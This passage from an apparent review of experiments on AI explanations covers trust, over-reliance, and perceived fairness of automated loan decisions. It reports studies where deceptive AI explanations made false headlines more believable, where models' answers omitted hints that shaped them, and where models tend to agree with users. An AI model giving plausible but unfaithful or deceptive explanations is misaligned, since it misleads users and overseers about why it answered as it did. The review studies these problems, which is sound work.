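Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, tested for confirmation bias and found little. In their first experiment, 213 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true, and most of them then saw AI-written explanations and judged again. One kind of explanation was based on the claim's wording, and the other on who had made the claim and where. Some participants saw both kinds reach the same conclusion, and others saw them reach opposite conclusions.

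| Explanations shown | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Wording only | 73% |
| Speaker and setting only | 71% |
| Both, in agreement | 85% |
| Both, in conflict | 61% |

People rated conflicting pairs of explanations as more useful than a single explanation, even though they answered correctly less often with the pairs. Gong and colleagues suspected that people use whichever explanation in a conflicting pair supports what they already think. That would make people who saw these pairs more likely than others to keep their first answers and grow more confident in them, but neither effect was pronounced. People mostly kept their first answers in every condition, and confidence rose most when the two explanations agreed.

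Still, some participants in a second experiment described doing what Gong and colleagues had suspected. After reading two explanations that contradicted each other, one wrote, "I am sure my final choice is always right". Others went through the arguments carefully and became less certain, and a mixture of these responses could leave the averages unchanged. The experiment compared kinds of explanation, so it couldn't show whether an explanation influenced readers more when it supported their own view than when it opposed it, which is what Bauer and colleagues measured.

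### Changing an answer

Researchers can also study prior beliefs by counting how often people change an answer when an AI system contradicts them. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 283 people predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. When the AI system's suggestion differed from a participant's first choice, the participant switched 43% of the time. Compared with a suggestion alone, explanations in full sentences multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5, and bar charts by about 4.9. Both estimates are very rough, with plausible values from just above 1 or 2 to more than 20.

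Many participants also switched when they should not have. Among those with no experience of AI who read explanations in full sentences, 77% switched when the AI was right and they were wrong, but 73% switched when the AI was wrong and they were right. The explanations convinced them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Among participants with AI experience, the figures were 51% and 37%, so they were better at telling the two apart, but they also rejected a lot of good advice. People's prior attitude to AI in general may therefore matter as much as their prior beliefs about the specific case.

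Many people barely read the explanations. They spent about half as long on the AI's suggestion when it matched their own choice as when it didn't. To test attention, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, and 87% of participants missed it, all of them in cases where the AI had agreed with them. Edwards and Smith had seen the same habit in people reading political arguments, who spent longer on the ones they disliked. Prior beliefs can therefore influence reading without making people hostile to anything, because people only glance at explanations of answers they welcome and so miss the mistakes in them.

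In the newest of these experiments, *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read descriptions of patients, chose the most likely of three diagnoses and then listened to a recommendation with a short explanation, spoken in either a human-like or a mechanical voice. Participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The voice made no detectable difference.

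Those two percentages don't show the strong confirmation bias that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see in them. Sensible people also change their minds more often when someone disagrees with them than when someone agrees. Showing bias would require knowing how often participants should have changed their diagnosis, and the researchers deliberately didn't score any diagnosis as correct. Confidence rose after agreement and hardly changed after contradiction, which is more suggestive of bias, but this is also hard to interpret because many of the contradicted participants were by then rating their confidence in a different diagnosis. Because every recommendation came with an explanation, the study can't show what the explanations added.

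They do cite research on professionals that points more clearly to an effect of prior belief. In one experiment, mental-health professionals and students rated an AI recommendation as more trustworthy and accepted it more readily when it matched the diagnosis they had already made. In another, pathologists who had misjudged the extent of a tumour kept their wrong estimate when the AI made the same mistake.

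### Why the results differ

These results conflict less than they seem to because the studies tested beliefs of very different strengths. Participants in the news study had formed their opinion of a paragraph only a minute or so earlier and had no reason to defend it. The property experts had formed theirs over years of work, and even they showed a clear asymmetry only for beliefs they were confident about. Spillner and colleagues found a slight sign of the same pattern within a single task, where people were less likely to give up their first choice the longer they had spent on it.

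The way researchers measure change also matters. A slider can record that an expert moved €87 instead of €268, but someone who has to pick "left", "right" or "centre" may become much less sure of her answer without changing it. The news and misinformation studies did ask about confidence, but neither compared the influence of explanations that fit a reader's beliefs with the influence of those that didn't. They are therefore weak evidence against the effect that Bauer and colleagues found. One sample of property experts is also weak evidence that the effect is general.

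The stakes were low in all of these experiments. Bauer and colleagues paid people for accuracy, which gave them a reason to accept an unwelcome explanation if it might be right. Someone who has just been turned down by a system has a reason to reject its explanation. Lord, Ross and Lepper also chose students with firm, opposing views, while the AI experiments did not select participants for their beliefs. Ruth is sure that she would have repaid the loan, and she has a personal interest in being right. If she resembles anyone in these studies, it is the confident expert reading a figure that contradicts her, and the pull of 0.145 may well be too high an estimate for her.

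## Effects of explanations on the trust of people who use AI

Explanations changed what the property experts believed about flats, but that doesn't mean the experts trusted the model more. Atf and Lewis (2025) statistically combined the results of 90 other studies that examined trust directly, in a *meta-analysis* titled *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* They found that people trust AI systems a little more when the systems are more explainable.

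### A weak link with trust

The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196, on a scale where 0 means the two show no tendency to rise and fall together and 1 means they do so exactly. Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, which means that about 4% of the variation in trust goes with variation in explainability. If both follow a bell curve, then of two users picked at random, the one with the more explainable system will also be the more trusting one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link.

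The average is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218, but the individual studies disagreed a good deal. A statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation between their results reflects real differences between the studies and how much is luck. It attributed 78% to real differences. Another statistic, tau², measures how widely the true correlations vary from study to study. It was 0.009, and its square root, 0.095, is their standard deviation. Atf and Lewis don't calculate what these figures imply for a new study, but a rough estimate is

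$$0.196 \pm 1.96 \times \sqrt{0.009} \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.38$$

A hospital that starts explaining its AI system's outputs might find almost no link between the explanations and trust, or a link about twice as strong as the average.

Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract but "weak" in their results, where they classify anything between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. More seriously, they averaged very different measures of trust. Sixty of the studies used questionnaires, and the other 30 used qualitative methods such as interviews and observation. It is unclear how anyone could calculate a correlation from those 30.

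A correlation also doesn't show that explanations caused the trust. Someone who already likes a system may rate everything about it highly, including its explanations. Or people may trust it for another reason. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. Detailed accounts of the calculations made little difference to them. They trusted the tool mainly because they believed researchers had built it, not a for-profit company.

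Evidence about doctors is just as mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) screened 778 articles and found only ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust. Explanations increased trust in five studies, had no effect in three, and either increased or decreased it in the other two, depending on the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One involved two doctors, and another didn't clearly report its number of participants.

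One of the five positive results came from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, who were more inclined to trust and use AI if they found its results explainable, though causation could run in either direction. In an experiment with 223 doctors, marks on X-rays showing the reason for the AI system's advice had little or no effect on trust, but they made doctors in internal and emergency medicine more accurate, though not radiologists. An explanation can therefore improve decisions without increasing trust, and a study that measures only trust would miss that benefit.

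### A smaller gain in accuracy

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined results from 27 articles on how often people chose correctly between fixed options. Haag measured differences between groups in standard deviations, which show how much individuals typically vary.

Most of the benefit of giving people an AI system's predictions with explanations came from the predictions. People who had both did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who had the predictions alone. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants, and its 95% interval ran from 0.01 to 0.16. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person with explained predictions would beat a random person without help about 64% of the time, but would beat someone with unexplained predictions only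 about 53% of the time.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, checking, for example, whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they reported results selectively. The gain from explanations was 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those at high risk. Only four studies were at high risk, but without them the overall gain falls to 0.07, which could be due to chance. The type of explanation made no clear difference, though feature attributions did slightly better (0.11) than counterfactuals (−0.02).

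On Haag's scale, a correlation of 0.196 would correspond to a difference in trust of about 0.4 between two groups of equal size, more than four times the gain in accuracy. The two meta-analyses cover different studies, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if explanations raise trust much more than they improve decisions, some of the extra trust is probably undeserved, unless people trusted these systems too little without them.

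### Trusting wrong answers

Trust can rise even when the content of explanations stays the same. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of an AI system for clinicians that used the same core prediction model and gave the same explanations. One version also sensed the user's emotions and adapted how it delivered the explanations, and participants rated it as more reliable and trustworthy. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, replied that delivering explanations this way might also make wrong advice harder to reject. In their *Authors' Reply* (2026), Bae, Zhang and colleagues agreed and acknowledged that they had not measured whether people relied on the system appropriately.

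*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a diagnosis without checking whether it fits the patient's symptoms. Average accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept any answer to a yes-or-no question, right or wrong. If the system is right 90% of the time, people will give the right answer 8 points more often, and the explanation will seem to help. If the system is right half the time, their accuracy won't change. In both cases, they are 10 points more likely to accept a wrong answer.

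Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make this more pressing because they can write fluent explanations of almost anything. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) asked 308 Americans eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw an answer to each question, which was right half the time and came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. ChatGPT had written the explanations, including those for the wrong answers. The last column below averages participants' accuracy over right and wrong answers.

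| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Participant's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost 5. The second increase could be due to chance, but there is no evidence here that explanations made people better at catching mistakes. Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, and responses with an explanation but no sources averaged 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong.

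Sources worked better, lowering agreement with wrong answers by 10 points even though people clicked on a link only about a quarter of the time. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong, which is why participants who saw only the answers agreed more often with wrong ones than with right ones. With easier questions, people would depend less on the explanation.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested people who couldn't easily check an AI system's answers. They gave 125 high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and paid them extra for correctly judging whether the system's answer was right. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw the model's *reasoning trace*, the text that many current models write before they answer. Others saw a summary of the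 trace, an explanation arguing that the answer was correct, or one arguing both for and against it.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In the paper's table, people who saw reasoning traces accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that traces made people accept answers more often whether or not they were correct. Acceptance of wrong answers was about 4 points higher among people who saw the one-sided argument, but with only 25 people in each group, that difference could easily be due to chance.

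Deceptive explanations can do harm. The 2024 paper *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* reports an experiment in which an AI system told people that false news headlines were true. This increased people's belief in the headlines, and adding a deceptive explanation increased it further.

Medical training doesn't reliably keep people from accepting a convincing mistake. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors in dermatology answer questions, first alone and then with an AI system that cited medical texts. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, a doctor was right at first and the system was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the system's answer, but in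 only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The citations were passages from medical texts and did not explain how the model worked. The numbers are also small, and doctors who were already persuaded may have judged the citations more generously. The system was right on 93% of the questions where most of the doctors who rated the citations found them supportive, and on 66% of the others, so doctors generally had good reason to give weight to supportive citations. But because such citations usually accompany right answers, they are especially misleading when they accompany a wrong one.

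Some professionals trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were wrong switched to the AI system's correct advice only 10% of the time. When they were right and the system was wrong, they kept their answer 86% of the time. More trust would probably have helped them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found reports of clinicians accepting incorrect recommendations and of clinicians dismissing the system's alerts. Whether an explanation should raise or lower trust depends on how much the user already trusts the system and whether its answer is right.

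### Agreeing with the conclusion

People may also trust an explanation mainly because they like its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgement, with its reasoning, on whether the behaviour in a short scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in much of the reasoning. Participants said whether they noticed an error, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

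| Reasoning shown | Said there was an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Errors did lower trust, so people weren't ignoring the reasoning. But trust and agreement with the verdict had a correlation of 0.82, so each accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the other. Atf and Lewis's figure for explainability and trust was 4%. This comparison overstates the role of agreement, because Park and colleagues asked the same people both questions in a row, which tends to raise a correlation. Good reasoning may also have persuaded some people of the verdict and made them trust the system. Even so, people's trust in a moral judgement evidently has a lot to do with whether they agree with it.

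Phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the system, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect. Missing steps were the hardest errors to spot, and Park and colleagues found that they were also the most common errors in the reasoning that models actually produce. An explanation may therefore leave out the factor that mattered most without people noticing.

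### Convincing explanations that aren't faithful

Palod and colleagues also asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI system reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments but only 56.5% of the reasoning traces. Yet the one-sided arguments, which participants found most helpful, came from a different model that had played no part in reaching the answer and wrote them afterward.

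*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation *plausible* if it is convincing or resembles human reasoning. A plausible explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A faithful explanation of a bad decision helps people find the mistake, as when LIME revealed that a classifier was relying on snow, whereas a plausible but unfaithful explanation hides it.

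They give several reasons to doubt that language models explain themselves faithfully. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and it cannot consult a record of how it reached that answer. Asking for an explanation may also change the answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may match what the user already believes. A chatbot could in principle give Anna and Ben different explanations of the same refusal, and each friend could accept the one they received. Both would then trust the chatbot more without being any closer to agreeing with each other.

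One way to test faithfulness is to slip a hint into a question, such as a professor's supposed opinion about the answer, and check whether the model mentions the hint when it has influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports large differences between what three models wrote in their reasoning traces and what they wrote in their answers:

| Model | Mentioned the hint in its trace | Mentioned it in its answer |
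|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These percentages are approximate because they come from a keyword search. But someone who read only the answers would almost never have learned about the hint. Many users are in that position because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show summaries of their models' traces rather than the traces themselves, according to Palod and colleagues.

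The traces may not be faithful either. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that a trace can be a valid derivation of the answer without describing the computation the model performed. Similarly, a student who already knows the answer to a sum can write out a correct method she never used, and her teacher couldn't tell from the page that she hadn't used it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends the traces against part of this criticism, arguing that a trace that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes. When the researchers had a model answer the same question repeatedly, they became much more likely to find a trace that mentioned a professor's opinion. They take this as a sign that the opinion had mattered even when the model didn't mention it. For some other kinds of hint, repetition made almost no difference. The evidence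 is tentative because the language model they used to detect such mentions missed about two thirds of them. The distinction also matters less to the person reading the explanation than to researchers. If Ruth's postcode decided her application and her letter doesn't mention it, she is misled whether the letter is unfaithful or just incomplete.

Researchers don't have a dependable way to measure faithfulness. *Lie to Me* rated the models as faithful 69.7% of the time with one scoring method and 82.6% with another. A common alternative is to delete the words that an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that this is unreliable for language models, because removing a single comma can change an output, and a model may still classify a review as positive after every positive word is deleted. A loan officer is unlikely to be able to tell whether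 a model's explanations are faithful if specialists with full access to the model can't agree.

### Explanations that make people more careful

Some explanations seem to help people spot mistakes, often by giving them a reason to doubt the answer. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People gave more correct answers when they saw contradictory explanations than consistent ones. This is close to DARPA's aim of letting users see a system's weaknesses.

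A warning about bias may have a similar effect. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), Daish, Dix and colleagues asked 48 people without legal training to decide whether to grant parole, using profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. The participants decided alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart showing how ethnically biased the AI system might be. Their decisions showed less sex and ethnic bias with the charts than when they decided alone, and were marginally fairer than with recommendations only. However, the researchers had generated the bias figures at random, so the participants learned nothing true about any real model. The charts may have worked simply by making them more careful.

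In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people arguments for and against an answer gave the best results, though the groups were too small to be sure. People who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than people who saw no explanation, but both groups accepted 57.3% of answers overall. Those who saw a one-sided argument accepted 66%. A company that chose its explanations by how often users accepted the answer, or by how helpful users found them, would pick the one-sided argument, even though people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

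## Experiments with people on the receiving end of AI decisions

In most of the experiments described so far, people who disliked an AI system's answer could ignore it, but Ruth can't ignore the bank's. She didn't choose the model, she is the one harmed if it is wrong about her, and she already knows the bank has turned her down when she reads the explanation. A loan officer reads an explanation to decide whether to follow a prediction, whereas Ruth reads it to decide whether the bank treated her fairly. Experiments on affected people therefore mostly measure *perceived fairness*.

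These experiments take their questions from older research on courts and workplaces. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, summarise its central finding that people who think a procedure was fair can see even an unfavourable result as fair. If the same applies to AI decisions, a good explanation might reconcile Ruth to her refusal. Researchers usually separate *distributive* fairness (whether people got what they deserved), *procedural* fairness (whether the process was right) and *informational* fairness (whether people received a full and honest account). Ruth could find the letter thorough and still think she didn't deserve the refusal.

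### Comparing styles of explanation

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote short stories about people whom a computer had turned down for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, moved off an overbooked flight, or locked out of their bank account. Every story ended badly. The explanations came in four styles:

- how much each input had counted for or against the person (a feature attribution);
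- how far each input would have had to differ to change the decision (a counterfactual);
- the most similar case in the system's data;
- figures on the outcomes of people of the same age, gender or occupation.

The researchers first interviewed 19 people, then divided 325 others into five groups online. Four groups each saw one style of explanation throughout, and the fifth saw no explanations. The style made little difference. It affected ratings of whether the process was fair only in the loan stories, where the effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), though it had a clearer effect on whether people thought the system had used appropriate factors. The published tests appear to compare the four styles with each other, so they provide little evidence on whether an explanation is better than none.

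In a further experiment, 65 people read about one applicant whom four lenders or insurers had all turned down, each explaining its decision in a different style. This time the style mattered, and people rated the process as less fair when the explanation described a similar case, especially compared with the counterfactual style. Someone who applies to several banks might compare explanations this way, but Ruth can't because she has only one letter.

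The interviews suggest why changing the style of explanation achieves so little. Several people objected to judging someone by what others had done. Another called a decision "not fair at all really, but it's understandable" from the company's point of view. The online ratings fit this, since thinking the person deserved the outcome had a correlation of 0.69 with thinking the process was fair, but only 0.36 with understanding the process. Binns and colleagues dropped the airline story from the online experiments because nearly all the interviewees had judged it very unfair, although most of them would have read it with an explanation.

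People's preferences also depend on what the decision is about. In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025) assigned each of 698 people in the United States to one of six scenarios, such as a loan refusal, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and asked them to rank six explanations of the decision. Overall, people preferred a complete list of causes and found it the most trustworthy. After a loan refusal, however, they preferred a short counterfactual and a short comparison with an applicant who had got the loan.

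How well a short explanation works depends heavily on which reason it gives. In their written comments, 135 of the participants judged explanations by whether they mentioned inputs that seemed important or irrelevant. "Income matters," wrote one. Ruth's counterfactual about debts would probably satisfy someone who already thinks debts matter most, and might annoy someone who doesn't. But Ahn and colleagues asked people to rank explanations against each other and had no comparison group that received no explanation, so even the top-ranked explanation may not have made the refusal seem any fairer.

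### How much to disclose

Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021), in *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*, varied the amount of information instead. They trained a model on a public dataset of home loan applications and showed 58 people two applicants it had rejected. One group saw only the applicant's details. Another also saw how the model ranked those details by importance, and a third saw all this plus three changes that would each have secured the loan. The table gives average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

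| | Details only | Details and ranking | Details, ranking and counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 3.17 | 3.87 | 4.12 |
| Informational fairness | 2.79 | 3.33 | 3.92 |
| Procedural fairness | 3.28 | 3.40 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.92 | 3.39 | 3.83 |

Every rating rose with the amount of information, but procedural fairness rose only about half as much as informational fairness. The procedural increase was statistically significant only between the first group and the third, and became doubtful once the researchers allowed for participants' gender. How well people understood the explanation correlated strongly with informational fairness (0.69) and weakly with procedural fairness (0.23), and the weak correlation could be due to chance. This was a pilot study, and Schoeffer and colleagues urge "utmost caution" about its numbers.

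*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports that a later study by Schoeffer and others had similar results. More information again raised perceived informational fairness, but it also enabled people to question how the lender used the inputs. Simply naming the inputs did no better than giving no explanation.

### Explanation, human oversight and appeal

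Yurrita and colleagues ran an experiment that separates explanation from two other things people ask for, human oversight and a chance to appeal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, who applies to a bank online and hears a few hours later that it has refused the loan. The researchers varied three features of the process independently:

- *Explanation.* Some participants saw how much each input had counted and what changes would have got Kim the loan. The rest saw only what information the bank had asked for.
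- *Human oversight.* In some versions an employee checked any decision about which the system had low confidence. In others the process was fully automatic.
- *Contestability.* Kim either had no appeal, could object and send new information to be reassessed in the same way, or could ask a person with no earlier part in the case to decide afresh on the same information.

The loan was for either a house or a holiday, which made 24 versions. Participants rated informational and procedural fairness with several questions each, and overall fairness with one, on scales from −3 to 3. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and set a strict threshold for significance because they were testing eleven of them.

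Explanations raised perceived informational fairness, the chance to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness, and human oversight raised neither. These effects did not detectably differ between loans for a house and loans for a holiday.

Explanations had a large effect on ratings of informational fairness. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant who saw the explanation would give a higher rating than one who didn't about 77% of the time. But participants were judging whether the bank's information was thorough, reasonable, tailored to Kim and understandable, so the effect mostly means that they noticed the explanation and thought it was decent. The effect carried over only partly to procedural fairness. In an unplanned analysis, explanations made the process seem more consistent, perhaps because people could see that the bank applied the same criteria to everyone.

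The effect of appeals has a similar weakness. One of the seven questions about procedural fairness was about whether a decision could be corrected, and appeals affected the answers to that question far more than the others. They did less to persuade people that Kim had a say:

| Average rating (−3 to 3) | No appeal | Appeal with new information | Fresh decision by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice in the process | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
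| Kim could influence the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

Both kinds of appeal raised the average ratings, but all the averages stayed below zero. The two kinds did not differ significantly in overall procedural fairness, although people thought the fresh decision by a person was more ethical.

The data were about seven times as likely if human oversight had no effect on procedural fairness as if it had one. People rated the process as slightly less consistent and more biased when an employee was involved. Yet 75 participants, some of whom had read about the employee, wrote that they wanted more human involvement. Some wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with someone at the bank. The employee in the story checked the system's work but never spoke to Kim, which may be why the oversight didn't make the process seem fairer. Yurrita and colleagues also suggest that people think of a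 decision-maker as either human or not, and that participants still saw this one as a machine.

Procedural fairness seems to matter more than informational fairness to people's overall opinion. Each extra point of procedural fairness was associated with a 0.87-point rise in overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for informational fairness. The same people gave all these ratings within a few minutes, and the planned analysis didn't test whether explanations or appeals changed the overall rating directly. But the results suggest that a bank with money for only one improvement might do better to offer an appeal than a longer letter.

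Earlier studies that Yurrita and colleagues cite are less consistent. Vaccaro and colleagues found that none of the appeal procedures they tested improved perceived fairness. Lyons and colleagues found that people thought appeals were fairest when they accepted new information, because this gave the person appealing a voice. Nagtegaal found that public employees saw some management decisions as procedurally fairer when a person and an algorithm made them together. The evidence for appeals is promising but limited, and the effect of human oversight may depend on what the human does.

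Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that the effect of an appeal depended on whether Kim had received an explanation. They had expected it to, because an appeal should be more useful to someone who knows the reasons for a decision. But participants only read that an appeal existed. If they had needed to write one, they might have discovered that without an explanation they could say only that they disagreed.

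In a separate paper, *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) argues that researchers have treated explanations as ends in themselves, when they should ask how explanations relate to people's right to contest decisions. This requires explaining why an organisation built and used the system as it did, as well as what produced a particular output. For Ruth, that would mean explaining the 75% cutoff and the decision to count addresses. People seem to want to dispute such choices. When Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people in a preliminary study what they would contest about a refused loan, 28 mentioned the factors or their weights, and 10 mentioned AI being used at all.

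### Winning and losing

Yurrita and colleagues told the story about a third person and had the bank refuse Kim in all 24 versions, both to reduce the influence of outcome favourability. Binns and colleagues also showed people only unfavourable decisions, as did Schoeffer and colleagues. With this design, researchers could find that an explanation raises fairness ratings from 3 to 3.5 out of 7 without learning that an approval would have raised them to 5.5.

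Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, did vary the outcome, in an experiment set on a crowdsourcing platform. They also varied what they told people about the algorithm and how its owners had developed it. People rated the algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour, and this raised its rating by more than describing it as very biased against particular demographic groups lowered it. The size of the outcome's effect depended on people's education and gender and on some aspects of how the algorithm had been developed, so procedure mattered to some extent. As in Kim's case, there was no evidence that adding human review made the decisions seem fairer.

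*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, which gave non-experts one of five styles of explanation, including one based on the results of an audit. Explanations generally improved understanding, but perceived fairness depended more on whether the outcome was favourable than on the style of explanation. This is only limited evidence that outcomes matter more than explanations, because styles of explanation differ from each other less than an explanation differs from none.

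An explanation can also raise or lower trust depending on the outcome. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Kizilcec in which an algorithm adjusted the marks that students had given each other's work. Telling students how the algorithm worked increased their trust. Also showing them the original marks and the adjustments reduced trust among those who hadn't got the grade they expected. The important prior belief here was the students' belief about themselves. Ruth, who is sure she would have repaid the loan, resembles a student who expected a better grade.

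### Dividing real goods

Lee and colleagues gave people a small but real stake in an algorithm's decision. They brought 71 people into a laboratory, in 23 groups of two to seven, to share drinks, crisps, chocolate and other food, which they kept. Each person gave points to the items according to how much they wanted them. An algorithm from Spliddit, a public website for dividing things fairly, then allocated the food.

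Participants rated the fairness of the result three times: when they first saw it, after an explanation, and after a chance to change it. The explanation described the algorithm's rules, then showed everyone's points in a table with the final allocation marked. Each person could then try other allocations on screen before the group discussed whether to adopt one.

Describing the rules was not enough to make the results seem fair. The table had a larger effect, but it made the results seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Some people who had felt sorry for a neighbour with an unappealing snack were relieved to see that the neighbour had wanted it. Others had been content until they saw that someone else had received a share worth far more points. The explanation alone did not make people who initially thought their own share was unfair see it as fairer.

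Part of the trouble was a disagreement about the standard. The algorithm looked for the allocation that gave the highest product of everyone's points. Suppose one allocation gives two people 600 and 400 points' worth, and another gives them 480 each. The products are

$$600 \times 400 = 240{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 480 \times 480 = 230{,}400$$

so the algorithm would choose the unequal allocation. Eight participants said that their idea of fairness differed from the algorithm's. One of them had seen nothing wrong with the rule when he read it, and objected only after the table showed him what it did. His disagreement with the algorithm existed before the explanation, but he needed the explanation to find it.

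The chance to change the result improved perceived fairness in every group, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many people tried to find a better division, failed, and concluded that the algorithm's division was about as good as possible. The discussion also helped because people could give reasons they couldn't express in points, such as wanting a particular snack for a flight.

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from having control, because the changes always came last, after the explanation and together with a conversation, and there was no comparison group without them. The situation was also unusually favorable, since everyone had helped produce the result by giving out points, the group could overrule the algorithm, and nobody had much to lose. Ruth has none of these advantages with her bank, and she can't look at a table of what the other applicants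 got.

### What imagined refusals leave out

In the other experiments that measured how fair a refusal seemed, participants only read about the refusal and lost nothing by it. The bank's decision about Kim had no consequences for Yurrita and colleagues' participants, half of whom finished in under eight minutes. In the experiment where Binns and colleagues divided participants into five groups, only a quarter had ever applied for a loan and 14% had had an account frozen.

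Participants in experiments with invented applicants also know only what they are told about Kim, so they have no independent reason to think the system is wrong. Ruth knows about her month in hospital, so she would notice if an explanation left it out, even if the explanation looked complete to an outsider. These experiments therefore don't test one of the main ways in which prior beliefs could stop an explanation from working.

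This could make explanations look more effective than they are, but it may sometimes do the opposite. Binns and colleagues cite research in which people cared more about procedure after a bad outcome than after a good one. Someone who has really lost something might also read the explanation more carefully. While testing their materials, Binns and colleagues found that people mostly ignored the explanations until they were put in separate dialogue boxes.

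A story also can't show whether an appeal works, because Kim doesn't file one, wait for an answer or lose again. A fairness rating is only indirect evidence of acceptance. Someone may call a procedure fair and still move her money to another bank, or think it unfair but give up because fighting it isn't worth the trouble.

### Making an unfair system look fair

A rise in perceived fairness, like a rise in trust, is welcome only if it is warranted. If Ruth's bank discriminates, an explanation that convinces her it doesn't may stop her from appealing, and the bank will keep making the same mistake. Binns and colleagues warn about explanations that raise perceived justice by exploiting weaknesses in people's reasoning. Yurrita and colleagues say designers should aim for *appropriate* fairness perceptions, which are high only when the system is fair. Neither team tested whether participants'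 perceptions were appropriate, because the explanations in their experiments described invented decisions, not those of a real system.

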